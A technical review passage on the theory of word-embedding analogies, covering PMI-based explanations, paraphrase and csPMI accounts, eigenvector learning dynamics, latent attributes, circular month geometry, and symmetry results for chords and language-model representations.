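Subtracting $\log p(w)$ and $\log p(w')$ from $\log p(w,w')$ leaves

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,w')\approx\frac{v_w\cdot v_{w'}}{d}$$

Levy and Goldberg could derive such a result only for vectors with enough dimensions to fit every PMI value. Here it also holds for vectors with fewer dimensions.

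But the approximation is rough. When Arora and colleagues fitted PMI on 3 billion words of Wikipedia, the average error was 17%. Solving an analogy combines six dot products, and the best answer usually beats the runner-up by less than the error. In principle, the errors could make the method fail.

They explain why this doesn't happen by treating the offset as the solution to a regression. They assume that the ratio condition holds approximately, so each log ratio is a value typical of the relation plus noise. Every context word then supplies one equation for the offset. With a vocabulary of 68,430 words and, say, 300 dimensions, there are over 200 equations for each unknown, and much of the noise averages out. They prove that the relative error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the size of the vocabulary. In this example, the factor is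 about one fifteenth. The proof requires that the word vectors vary enough in every direction and that the noise doesn't line up with their main directions.

This is a good argument for why short vectors may do better on analogies than long ones. But it assumes the ratio condition, so it can't explain where the condition comes from. The remaining noise is also larger than the theorem suggests. For each relation in the Google set, Arora and colleagues found the direction that best fits all the offsets. The average cosine between an offset and this direction was 0.51, so only about a quarter of an offset's squared length lies along it.

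Critics have mostly attacked isotropy. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, point out that it would give the PMI matrix $d$ equal eigenvalues, whereas the measured eigenvalues vary widely. The vectors that Arora and colleagues trained don't have a flat spectrum either, since their smallest singular value was 11 and the quadratic mean was 34.3. The eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, so the smallest eigenvalue is only about a tenth of the average. The regression argument still holds with that much unevenness, because it requires only a lower limit on the smallest singular value. The objection therefore weakens the wandering-topic account more than the argument about noise.

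Allen and colleagues add that PMI vectors lie on a curved surface and aren't evenly spread. But the premise is about low-dimensional vectors, not full PMI vectors, so Mimno and Thompson's finding that trained word2vec vectors lie in a narrow cone is more direct evidence against it. Allen also objects that the model gives each word one vector, while word2vec learns two, and that it predicts a linear relation between a vector's squared length and the logarithm of the word's frequency. Arora and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the two in vectors trained on their own objective, but a much weaker one in word2vec and GloVe.

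Korchinski and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an even spread of vectors has nothing to do with relations between words. In real text, the strongest patterns in the PMI matrix already separate words by meaning, in ways that correlate with analogies. A theory that starts with evenly spread vectors has to add those relations afterwards.

### Opposite sides of equal length

Ethayarajh and colleagues begin with the geometry. The opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so they ask what co-occurrence statistic determines the distance between two word vectors. Suppose that every context vector is the matching word vector multiplied by the same positive number $\lambda$. Then

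$$\lambda\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\mathrm{PMI}(x,x)+\mathrm{PMI}(y,y)-2\,\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)$$

The first two terms depend on how often each word recurs near itself. Suppose also that this probability, $p(w\mid w)$, has the same value $r$ for all words. The formula then simplifies to

$$\lambda\lVert x-y\rVert^2=2\log r-\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)$$

$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y)=\log\big[p(x\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)\big]$$

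They call this quantity the co-occurrence shifted PMI (csPMI). They prove that, for vectors that fit PMI exactly, an analogy between $x_1:y_1$ and $x_2:y_2$ holds if and only if the two pairs have the same csPMI, the csPMI of $x_1$ and $x_2$ equals that of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the PMI vectors of all four words lie in one plane.

The four-word language meets these conditions. The probability of "king" given "queen" is 0.30, as is the probability of "queen" given "king", so their csPMI is log 0.09, or −2.41. "Man" and "woman" have the same csPMI. The csPMI of "king" and "man" is −3.79, as is that of "queen" and "woman".

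Real text is less obliging, and Allen disputes nearly every premise:

- The vectors need as many dimensions as the rank of the matrix they fit, far more than anyone uses.
- Lying in a plane is a large part of what makes four points in a high-dimensional space a parallelogram, so assuming it leaves much of the puzzle unsolved.
- A constant $p(w\mid w)$ would mean that "the" and "nevertheless" are equally likely to recur within a few words.
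- If context vectors are multiples of word vectors, the PMI matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, but real ones do.
- csPMI is a new statistic with no evident meaning, so the theorem risks restating one unexplained fact in terms of others.

The theorem also has a gap. Its conditions make opposite sides equal in length, which is necessary for a parallelogram but not sufficient, even in a plane. For example, the pairs (0, 0) to (3, 1) and (1, 1) to (4, 0) both have offsets of length √10, and the other two sides both have length √2, but the offsets are different vectors, (3, 1) and (3, −1).

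Ethayarajh and colleagues describe their conditions as idealised and argue that a theory can be useful even when its conditions aren't met exactly. Among words that recur near themselves at all, they found a correlation of 0.825 between a word's frequency and how often it recurs. Squared distance between word2vec vectors had a correlation of 0.502 with negative csPMI, which gives distance a partial interpretation. Across the Google relations, accuracy tended to be lower where csPMI varied more between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70.

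Rare words could also produce that last result, which looks like the strongest support for the theory. Common countries and their capitals had a csPMI variance of 0.35 and an accuracy of 95.4%, while countries and their currencies had a variance of 4.0 and an accuracy of 9.2%. The typical country and capital occurred together over 3,400 times, but the typical country and currency did so only 19 times. With so few occurrences, both the csPMI estimates and the vectors are noisy, whether or not one explains the other. Accuracy on the standard test also depends on how close the vectors are, not only on whether their offsets are parallel.

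Korchinski and colleagues cite an experiment that is harder to reconcile with the theory. It removed every co-occurrence of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart, such as "king" with "queen", from a corpus, and this didn't destroy the analogies. The csPMI of "king" and "queen" is then minus infinity, so the distance between their vectors must depend on their other neighbours.

### One pair of words as a paraphrase of another

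Allen and Hospedales look for a statistical meaning of "man is to king" by treating it as a transformation of one word into another. "King" paraphrases the set {man, royal}, so adding "royal" to the context of "man" turns it into something like "king". Some transformations also have to remove context, which they do by adding words to the target word's set. A word $x$ becomes $x^*$ by adding the words $\mathcal W^+$ and subtracting the words $\mathcal W^-$ if the set $\{x\}\cup\mathcal W^+$ paraphrases the set $\{x^*\}\cup\mathcal W^-$. This requires the two sets to have nearly the same induced distribution.

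On this definition, "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to $b^*$" means that adding and subtracting the same words turns $a$ into $a^*$ and $b$ into $b^*$. Adding $a^*$ and subtracting $a$ always works for the first pair, because it only requires $\{a,a^*\}$ to paraphrase itself. Allen and Hospedales show that a choice of words that works for one pair in an analogy also works for the others, apart from dependence error. For the second pair, this choice requires $\{b,a^*\}$ to paraphrase $\{b^*,a\}$. So "man is to king as woman is to queen" amounts to the claim that {woman, king} paraphrases {queen, man}.

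The offsets follow from this by the same algebra as for sums. For any set $\mathcal W$,

$$\sum_{w\in\mathcal W}\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(c\mid\mathcal W)}{p(c)}-\sigma^{\mathcal W}(c)+\tau^{\mathcal W}$$

where $\sigma^{\mathcal W}(c)$ and $\tau^{\mathcal W}$ are the two dependence terms from the equation for sums. Write this equation for $\mathcal W=\{b,a^*\}$ and for $\mathcal W_*=\{b^*,a\}$, subtract the one from the other, and rearrange:

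$$\mathrm{PMI}_{b^*}-\mathrm{PMI}_b=\mathrm{PMI}_{a^*}-\mathrm{PMI}_a+\rho+\big(\sigma^{\mathcal W}-\sigma^{\mathcal W_*}\big)-\big(\tau^{\mathcal W}-\tau^{\mathcal W_*}\big)\mathbf 1$$

$$\rho(c)=\log\frac{p(c\mid\mathcal W_*)}{p(c\mid\mathcal W)}$$

The offsets are equal if the paraphrase error $\rho$ and the combined dependence errors are zero. A linear projection preserves this equality in low-dimensional vectors. word2vec's shift by $\log k$ cancels because both sets contain two words.

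Dependence errors are less of a problem in an analogy than when a single word paraphrases a set. A single word has no dependence errors to offset the set's $\sigma$ and $\tau$. In an analogy, each side has both terms, and they cancel if the words in one set depend on each other in much the same way as the words in the other. Allen and Hospedales illustrate this with the trivial analogy "man is to king as man is to king". Both sets are {man, king}, so the errors cancel completely, however strongly the two words depend on each other. If only one set formed a phrase, like {hot, dog}, the errors would probably differ and so not fully cancel.

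The four-word language gives a less trivial case. If words occur independently of each other given each context word, the co-occurrence ratios of "king" and "woman" multiply to 0.72 for every context word (1.8 × 0.4, 1.2 × 0.6, 0.6 × 1.2 and 0.4 × 1.8). Seeing both words together therefore gives no information about which other words are near, and their induced distribution is uniform, at 0.25 per context word. The same holds for "queen" and "man", so each set paraphrases the other exactly.

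A uniform distribution corresponds to a PMI vector of zeros, but the PMI vectors of "king" and "woman" add up to −0.329 in every entry. If one neutral word paraphrased {king, woman}, the sum would differ from that word's vector by −0.329 in every entry, which is the dependence error. The sum of "queen" and "man" has the same error, so the two errors cancel in the analogy and the parallelogram is exact.

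### The test on text8

Ethayarajh and colleagues object that this theory was presented without systematic evidence that real analogies behave this way. Fournier and Dunbar looked for such evidence in the text8 corpus, using analogies from BATS. They trained 500-dimensional word2vec vectors with one random pair per real pair, and turned off the flattened sampling of random words and the discarding of common words, both of which distort PMI.

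They first tested the assumption that word2vec compresses PMI vectors roughly linearly. For the 10,000 most frequent words, they compared each trained vector with the linear projection of the word's PMI vector. The average correlation was 0.643. "King" had one of the highest correlations, at 0.825, while many words were around 0.55. They set the PMI of word pairs that never occur together to zero, as if those pairs occurred together as often as chance predicts, which may have lowered the correlations. They concluded that the compression might be linear enough for the theory.

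Next they looked for the sets of words that the theory compares, such as {king, woman}. The words in only 16% of these sets occurred together within a five-word window, so the paraphrase error is undefined in this corpus for the other 84%. Yet vectors trained on the same corpus with the same window did about as well as expected on BATS.

For the sets that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar calculated the error terms from counts of three words at a time. The paraphrase error was smaller than the dependence error in all 30 relations they report. The paraphrase error vectors had lengths from 97 to 432, and the combined dependence errors from 514 to 1,302. These lengths mostly reflect how zeros were handled. When a context word occurred with one set but never with the other, the log ratio was infinite, and Fournier and Dunbar replaced it with the logarithm of $10^{15}$, about 34.5, so eight such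 context words are enough to give a length of 97.

For their main result, they took one set from each analogy, such as {king, woman}, and ranked all pairs from the 10,000 most frequent words by how closely they paraphrase it. If small paraphrase error explains why the analogy works, {queen, man} should be near the top. Instead, the average rank of the true pair ranged from 727,000 to 52 million, depending on the relation. For the 13 grammatical relations, the median rank was between 1.5 and 6.8 million.

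These ranks are out of about 100 million candidates, so a random pair would average rank 50 million. A true pair at rank 3 million does much better, since it is closer than 97% of the others. But this falls far short of the standard in the analogy test, where the correct word must rank first in the whole vocabulary. A fairer comparison would fix "man" and vary only the other word. Fournier and Dunbar report that the true pair still ranks very low among candidates that share a word with it.

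The printed definition of their closeness measure can't be quite right, because it keeps only the positive values of $\log p(\mathcal W\mid c)$, and the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Presumably they divided the probability by $p(\mathcal W)$ before taking the logarithm, which would make the difference between two sets' values match the paraphrase error wherever both values are positive.

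Sparse counts are a more serious problem. A pair of words that occurs together ten times in text8 has only a few dozen neighbours, out of a vocabulary of 71,290 words. Even if {king, woman} and {queen, man} had identical induced distributions, two samples that small would share few context words, and the measured error would be large. The measure probably also favours rare pairs, because two lists of mostly zeros are never very far apart. A useful control would be to split the occurrences of {king, woman} in half and measure the paraphrase error between the halves. If that error were as large as the error between {king, woman} and {queen, man}, the test would have measured only noise.

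So the true paraphrase errors could still be small, but the test shows that nobody can find the paraphrases in a corpus big enough to train vectors that solve the analogies. The theory therefore lacks the evidence needed to support it.

### An identity is not yet an explanation

In the 2022 thesis, Allen discusses the theory's reception and limitations without naming Fournier and Dunbar, but some of the remarks answer them. The central equations are identities, true of any words, so no experiment can refute them. The error terms depend on counts of three words, which are sparse and subject to sampling error. Also, not every analogy has to fit the template of a word transformation.

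These points are fair, but they defend the theory by narrowing what it explains. Allen accepts that it doesn't explain why the offset method works better for some kinds of relation than for others, which is the main pattern in the tests. It also doesn't explain why the query words have to be excluded as answers. If some analogies don't fit the template, the theory also needs a way to identify them without checking whether their offsets are parallel.

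The equations have a similar problem. Their errors add up to the gap between "king" minus "man" plus "woman" and the word proposed as the answer. Saying that the errors are small for "queen" therefore only restates that "queen" completes the parallelogram, unless someone measures the errors separately or gives a reason for them to be small. Allen and Hospedales plot the errors on text8 and find that their sum is smallest for "queen", but this had to be so if "queen" was the nearest word.

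The four-word language also shows that offsets can be parallel without paraphrase. Suppose that "king" and "woman" occur together near the context word "king" twice as often as independence would imply, with everything else unchanged. The induced distribution of {king, woman} becomes 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, while that of {queen, man} remains uniform. The paraphrase error becomes −0.470 for the context word "king" and 0.223 for the others. The dependence errors change by exactly the opposite amounts, so the changes cancel and the parallelogram remains exact.

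The offsets depend only on how often words occur in pairs, because word2vec trains only on pairs. The change affected only how often words occur in threes, so it could not alter the offsets. Paraphrase gives equal offsets a meaning when the dependence errors cancel, but the equality must be caused by whatever makes the pairwise ratios equal.

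## Latent attributes as the source of lines and circles

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to explain why co-occurrence ratios match in real text and why the match survives compression, which the earlier theories left open. It traces the ratios to latent attributes, which are unobserved properties of words, such as gender or season, that affect which words occur near them. It also works out which of the resulting patterns a small model learns.

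### The strongest patterns come first

To find out what vectors of realistic size learn, Karkada and colleagues approximate the training objective itself. Training starts from very small vectors, so every dot product $x$ is close to zero at first, and near zero

$$-\log\sigma(x)\approx\log 2-\tfrac12x+\tfrac18x^2$$

With one random pair for each real one, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) for words $i$ and $j$ is then, apart from a constant,

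$$-\tfrac12\big[p(i,j)-p(i)\,p(j)\big]\,x+\tfrac18\big[p(i,j)+p(i)\,p(j)\big]\,x^2$$

This expression is lowest when $x$ equals

$$M_{ij}=\frac{p(i,j)-p(i)\,p(j)}{\tfrac12\big[p(i,j)+p(i)\,p(j)\big]}$$

which is the bounded substitute for PMI. So the substitute is more than a patch for rare pairs. It is the value that word2vec's own loss favours while the dot products are small.

The loss still gives frequent pairs more weight. Karkada and colleagues reweight it so that every cell of $M$ counts equally. With their single matrix $W$, training then minimises the sum of squared differences between $WW^\top$ and $M$. The best solution in $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues, provided those eigenvalues are positive.

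Each eigenvector of $M$ is a list with one number for each word, and multiplying it by $M$ just scales it by its eigenvalue. In the four-word language, the list (1, 1, −1, −1) for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" separates royal words from ordinary ones. The row of $M$ for "king" is (0.571, 0.182, −0.500, −0.857). Multiplying it by the list, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 2.11. The row for "queen" also gives 2.11, and the other two rows give −2.11. The list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.11.

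Training from small weights doesn't learn all the eigenvectors at once. If $a_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in the word vectors and $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue, $a_k$ grows at the rate $a_k(\lambda_k-a_k)$. Growth is slow while $a_k$ is tiny, then speeds up, and levels off as $a_k$ approaches $\lambda_k$. The pattern reaches about half its final strength at time

$$\tau_k=\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\log\frac{\lambda_k}{a_k(0)}$$

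The logarithm varies little, so the time is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda_k$. For the four-word language, with a starting strength of 0.0001, the formula gives these times:

| Pattern over king, queen, man, woman | What it separates | Eigenvalue | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | royal from ordinary | 2.11 | 4.7 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | masculine from feminine | 0.75 | 11.9 |
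| 1, −1, −1, 1 | king and woman from queen and man | 0.03 | 178 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | nothing | −0.60 | never |

After the first step, "king" and "queen" have the same vector. After the second, the four words form an exact parallelogram. The third pattern would distort the parallelogram slightly, but the model learns it much later, and a model with two dimensions never learns it. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

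Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for vectors that start aligned with the top eigenvectors. For small random vectors, they argue that the alignment happens before the vectors grow much. Their argument drops terms that become negligible as the starting weights shrink, and they leave a fully rigorous version to future work. The theory also assumes that training takes infinitesimal steps and uses averages over the whole corpus.

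Despite these assumptions, the simplified model behaves much like word2vec. It answered 65.1% of the Google analogies correctly, against 68.0% for word2vec trained on the same text, and did slightly better on the rated word pairs in MEN (0.755 against 0.744). The strongest pattern in both models picks out names from biographies, such as "Jones" and "Scott". The second is about government and the third about geography. The eleventh pattern in word2vec, about warfare, is the tenth in the simplified model. By the hundredth pattern, the closest words have no obvious theme in either model.

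The patterns also grew at about the predicted times, even though the experiment used random batches of text and larger starting weights. But word2vec's patterns mix a little during training, so it doesn't learn them quite one at a time. Karkada and colleagues tested their simplifications separately and found that the clean steps came from weighting the cells equally, while approximating the loss hardly changed the course of learning.

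They also found that a handful of strong patterns supply most of the direction shared by the analogy offsets for pairs such as "went" and "going". Many of these patterns relate to history or change over time. The rest of each offset looks random, so the offsets for one relation statistically resemble random vectors with a single common vector added to each.

Extra dimensions at first add mostly to the common vector and later mostly to the noise. As the number of dimensions grows, the cosine between $b-a+c$ and the right answer drops sharply. Accuracy often does not drop with it, because the competing words also move further away. This helps explain how word2vec can do well on the standard test even when its offsets are far from parallel.

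### Attributes that multiply

These results show that small models keep the strongest patterns, but not why strong patterns should correspond to relations such as gender. Korchinski and colleagues propose that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. Write $\alpha_{ik}$ for attribute $k$ of word $i$, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. If both values are equally common, the co-occurrence ratio is

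$$\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}=\prod_k\big(1+s_k\,\alpha_{ik}\,\alpha_{jk}\big)$$

where $s_k$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute. Sharing a value multiplies the ratio by $1+s_k$, and differing multiplies it by $1-s_k$. The four-word language follows this rule exactly, with a strength of 0.5 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. "King" and "queen" share royalty but not gender, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2.

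The ratio condition that earlier theories had to assume now follows. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so when we divide $p(c\mid\text{queen})$ by $p(c\mid\text{king})$, every factor cancels except the one for gender. Dividing $p(c\mid\text{woman})$ by $p(c\mid\text{man})$ leaves the same factor, so the two ratios are equal for every context word $c$.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The product $\alpha_{ik}\alpha_{jk}$ can only be +1 or −1, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so each term is exactly

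$$\log(1+s_k\,\alpha_{ik}\,\alpha_{jk})=\delta_k+\gamma_k\,\alpha_{ik}\,\alpha_{jk}$$

$$\gamma_k=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}\qquad\qquad\delta_k=\tfrac12\log(1-s_k^2)$$

Adding up the terms gives

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\sum_k\delta_k+\sum_k\gamma_k\,\alpha_{ik}\,\alpha_{jk}$$

A word's PMI vector is therefore affine in its attributes, meaning it is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each attribute. Switching attribute $k$ from −1 to +1 adds $2\gamma_k\alpha_{jk}$ to the entry for context word $j$, whatever the word's other attributes. For gender, $\gamma$ is 0.203, so each entry changes by 0.405, which is the offset between "king" and "queen". If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the formula gains a term proportional to $\alpha_{ik}+\alpha_{jk}$, but the PMI vector is still affine.

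Raw ratios don't have this property. Multiplying out two factors gives

$$(1+s_1x_1)(1+s_2x_2)=1+s_1x_1+s_2x_2+s_1s_2\,x_1x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the products $\alpha_{ik}\alpha_{jk}$ for the two attributes. The last term depends on both attributes together, so the effect of gender differs between royal and ordinary words. In the four-word language, the calculation "king" − "man" + "woman" comes out as follows:

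| Context word | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI, king − man + woman | 0.182 | 0.588 | −0.916 | −0.511 |
| PMI, queen | 0.182 | 0.588 | −0.916 | −0.511 |
| Raw ratios, king − man + woman | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Raw ratios, queen | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Every entry for the raw ratios is off by 0.4. "Queen" is still the nearest word, at a distance of 0.80, but "king" is almost as close, at 0.89.

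Compression can restore the parallelogram for raw ratios in special cases. In this language, their eigenvalues are 4, 2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the weakest pattern combines royalty with gender. Three-dimensional vectors leave that pattern out. But this works only if each individual attribute is stronger than every combination. With strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the combination of the first two has a strength of 0.72 and enters the vectors well before the third attribute. With PMI, the combinations have eigenvalues of exactly zero. A language with $d$ attributes then has at most $d+1$ patterns, however unequal the attributes' strengths, whereas the wandering-topic theory requires the patterns to be about equally strong.

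Korchinski and colleagues compared raw ratios and their logarithms as targets on Wikipedia text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a range of vector dimensions. They added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm to keep the result finite. Logarithms gave better analogy accuracy, which levelled off at high dimensions. In simulated languages with eight attributes, logarithms reached 100% accuracy once the vectors had eight dimensions. Raw ratios did worse, and adding dimensions eventually reduced their accuracy when the attributes varied widely in strength.

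### Why deleting pairs does little harm

Real co-occurrence tables are noisy, and languages have no word for most combinations of attributes. The attribute model tolerates both because each attribute affects the whole table. In a language of $N$ words, the eigenvalue of an attribute is $\gamma_kN$. Random errors in the cells mostly cancel out, so their largest eigenvalue is about $2\sigma\sqrt N$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. With 256 words and $\sigma=1$, the largest eigenvalue of the noise is about 32, while an attribute as strong as royalty has an eigenvalue of 141. With 4,096 words, the figures are 128 and 2,250.

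In simulations, analogies still worked with errors of about this size, which are larger than any entry in the four-word PMI table. Using too many dimensions can reintroduce the noise. Accuracy begins to fail at roughly $\sqrt N/\sigma$ dimensions, which is 16 for the language of 256 words. In another test, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words in a language with 12 attributes, which removed over 97% of the table, and also added noise. Analogies still worked well with 12 or more dimensions.

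The same reasoning applies to removing the pairs that an analogy is about. Setting the PMI of "king" with "queen" and of "man" with "woman" to zero changes a quarter of the four-word table and leaves the two offsets about 21 degrees apart. In a language of thousands of words, it changes only one of the thousands of cells in each affected row. When Korchinski and colleagues removed such pairs from the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell very little.

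Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, had already tried it on the text itself. Starting with about 106 million sentences from the web, they removed, for each relation, every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal". They replaced each one with two sentences, each containing one of the words, to keep word frequencies about the same. In a stricter version, they replaced every sentence containing any two words from the relation, so that "Lisbon" never appeared with "Madrid" either. They then trained a variant of word2vec that predicts the middle word from its neighbours.

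| Relation | Original text | Pairs separated | All words in the relation separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family ("king", "queen") | 91.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| Nationality ("Spain", "Spanish") | 86.4% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| US city and state | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Google set, average of six relations | 51.9% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| BATS, average of twenty relations | 18.3% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

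On average, most of the accuracy remains. A program that has never seen "king" and "queen" in the same sentence can still complete the analogy, so it must learn gender from the other words around them. Deleting sentences from a Wikipedia corpus without replacing them had a similar effect, lowering accuracy on the Google relations from 59.0% to 52.0%.

But accuracy fell by a third on world capitals and by almost half on cities and states, which the averages don't show. The errors suggest that the program could still find the right country but was worse at picking out its capital. Given "Australia", "Canberra" and "Spain", it answered "Barcelona", with "Valencia" second and "Madrid" fifth. Part of the drop may be unrelated to offsets, because separating "Spain" from "Madrid" probably also moves their vectors apart, and the standard test favors vectors that are close together.

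Some of the accuracy drops in the harsher test come from losing text rather than losing word pairs. For famous names and their occupations, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 12.0% when Chiang and colleagues deleted sentences without replacing them, but only to 34.9% when they replaced them. Separating words can even raise accuracy, which went from 27.6% to 35.1% for opposites such as "before" and "after" in the harsher replacement test, although that test replaced about 40% of the corpus.

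### Months in a circle and years on a curve

A yes-or-no attribute represents gender reasonably well, but not the time of year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by several of the same researchers, extends the approach to attributes that vary continuously. It starts from the observation that in Wikipedia, how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are. This relative rate is about the same for "January" and "February" as for "November" and "December".

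If this holds exactly, each row of the month table is the row above shifted by one place. Write $C(n)$ for the table's value for two months $n$ apart. Multiplying the table by a wave that completes one cycle a year then gives back the same wave:

$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12}=\lambda\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}\qquad\qquad\lambda=\sum_n C(n)\cos\frac{2\pi n}{12}$$

To see why, replace $j$ with $i-n$ and expand the cosine. This produces a cosine term and a sine term. The sine term cancels because $C$ has the same value for $n$ months ahead as for $n$ months back. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the matching sine wave, with the same eigenvalue. In these two dimensions, month $i$ has coordinates proportional to

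$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\;\sin\frac{2\pi i}{12}\Big)$$

which places the twelve months 30 degrees apart on a circle.

Waves that complete two, three or more cycles a year are eigenvectors too. Which waves dominate depends on $C$. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between months, and for an exponential decline over many closely spaced dates, the size of the wave with $n$ cycles is proportional to

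$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{1+\ell^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where $\ell$ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls, in units of half a year. Slower waves are always larger, so the circle comes first. Adding a third dimension brings in a wave with two cycles, which bends the circle up and down like the edge of a Pringle.

On a circle, "one month later" is a rotation, so its offsets don't share a direction as they would in a parallelogram. The step from January to February is perpendicular to the step from April to May and opposite to the step from July to August, and the twelve steps of a year add up to zero. The offset method would therefore fail on this relation in this plane, even though the vectors represent it perfectly.

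Years don't wrap around, so their curve stays open. Its coordinates are still waves, but the ends of the range shift their frequencies away from whole numbers. The first coordinate rises steadily from the earliest years to the latest, while the second is highest in the middle and lowest at both ends, or the reverse. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curve, apart from kinks at the two world wars. Articles about the wars mention those years together unusually often, which breaks the rule that how often two years appear together depends only on the time between them.

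The same theory explains why a weighted sum of coordinates can recover a date from such a bent curve. A sum of slow and fast waves can approximate a straight line, and each added wave improves the fit. In theory, the squared error falls as one over the number of dimensions for dates, and as one over the square root of that number for places on a map. With the vectors of years from 1900 to 2020, the error for dates fell at the predicted rate. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, as they would if co-occurrence depended only on distance.

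The basic derivation also assumes that the full table has no negative eigenvalues, which isn't true of real text. It still correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually gets their absolute sizes wrong. A weaker assumption, that the distance rule applies to the positive and negative parts separately, gives the same curves.

### The circle without the months

The derivation so far uses the co-occurrence of months with each other and assumes enough dimensions to fit the whole table. The researchers then dropped both conditions, setting every month–month cell in the Wikipedia table to the value expected by chance and using 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the erased values.

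The information must have come from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that each seasonal word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and that its frequency at time $t$ is

$$p(i\mid t)=p(i)\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big]$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words are independent of each other once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

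$$\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}=1+K(t_i-t_j)$$

with $K$ determined by $g$. Co-occurrence again depends only on separation in time, but now for every seasonal word. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of such words, whereas erasing the months always affects just 144 cells.

In a table of the 12 months and 10 highly seasonal words, the circle of months reappeared even with the month–month cells erased. With the number words "one" to "seventeen" as helpers instead, the months came out in no clear order. The researchers picked the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors were associated with the months, so the test shows that such words can recover the circle, not that any ten words would. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary also helped, but more slowly.

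Lines and circles can occur in the same vector space. If season and yes-or-no attributes affect co-occurrence independently, their effects multiply. PMI is a logarithm, so it is the sum of a seasonal part and a part for each attribute. These parts are perpendicular when every combination of attributes exists for every season. A word's vector is then a point on the circle plus a fixed shift for each of its attributes.

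### The same shapes in language models

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* also compares these predictions with Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. The researchers gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the vector it computed at the last word. The vectors for months formed a circle and those for years formed an open bent curve, much as in the word vectors. For US states, the vectors from both Gemma and a Google model that turns texts into vectors had strong patterns that varied gradually across the map.

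Some patterns had other causes. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar vectors. Its strongest pattern for states mostly separated names it processes as one unit from names it splits into two, such as "New York", and the researchers left this pattern out. The comparison also shows only that the shapes agree. Retraining a language model on text with altered co-occurrence, as Chiang and colleagues did for word vectors, would be a stronger test of the cause.

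The single word vector for "May" mixes the month with the verb, which pulls it off the circle, so the researchers left it out when they computed the circle's plane. Gemma's representation of "May" is also off the circle when the prompt is just the name of the month. With the context of the longer prompt, it moves closer to its proper place as it passes through the model's layers. The theory covers fixed word vectors, so it doesn't predict this correction.

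### Chords and stars

Shifting every month by the same amount leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, so the shift is a symmetry of the table. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result to other symmetries. It proves that if a set of reversible moves leaves the table unchanged and can carry any word in the family to any other, those moves determine the possible shapes of the vectors. The coordinates must be the basic wave patterns that belong to that symmetry, and the text determines only how strong each pattern is. For a circle the patterns are sines and cosines, and for a sphere they are spherical harmonics, the corresponding waves on its surface.

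Storan and colleagues' first new case is tonal harmony in music, which has two symmetries. Transposition moves a whole chord up or down, and inversion turns its intervals upside down, which swaps major and minor. They counted how often chords occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach, and compared the table for the 24 major and minor chords with a version that obeys both symmetries exactly. The symmetric version has only 19 free values instead of 300, but it accounts for 82% of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much.

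The two strongest dimensions form the circle of fifths, the traditional ordering in which each chord is seven semitones above the last (C, G, D, A and so on). The strongest wave completes five cycles over the twelve semitones, compared with one cycle over the months. One semitone up is therefore a turn of 150 degrees, and a fifth up is 1,050 degrees, equivalent to 30 degrees backwards, so chords a fifth apart are adjacent. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions is 0.98. A small language model trained on chord sequences has the same circle, with a cosine of 0.91, though the strengths used in that prediction come from the model's own vectors rather than from chord counts.

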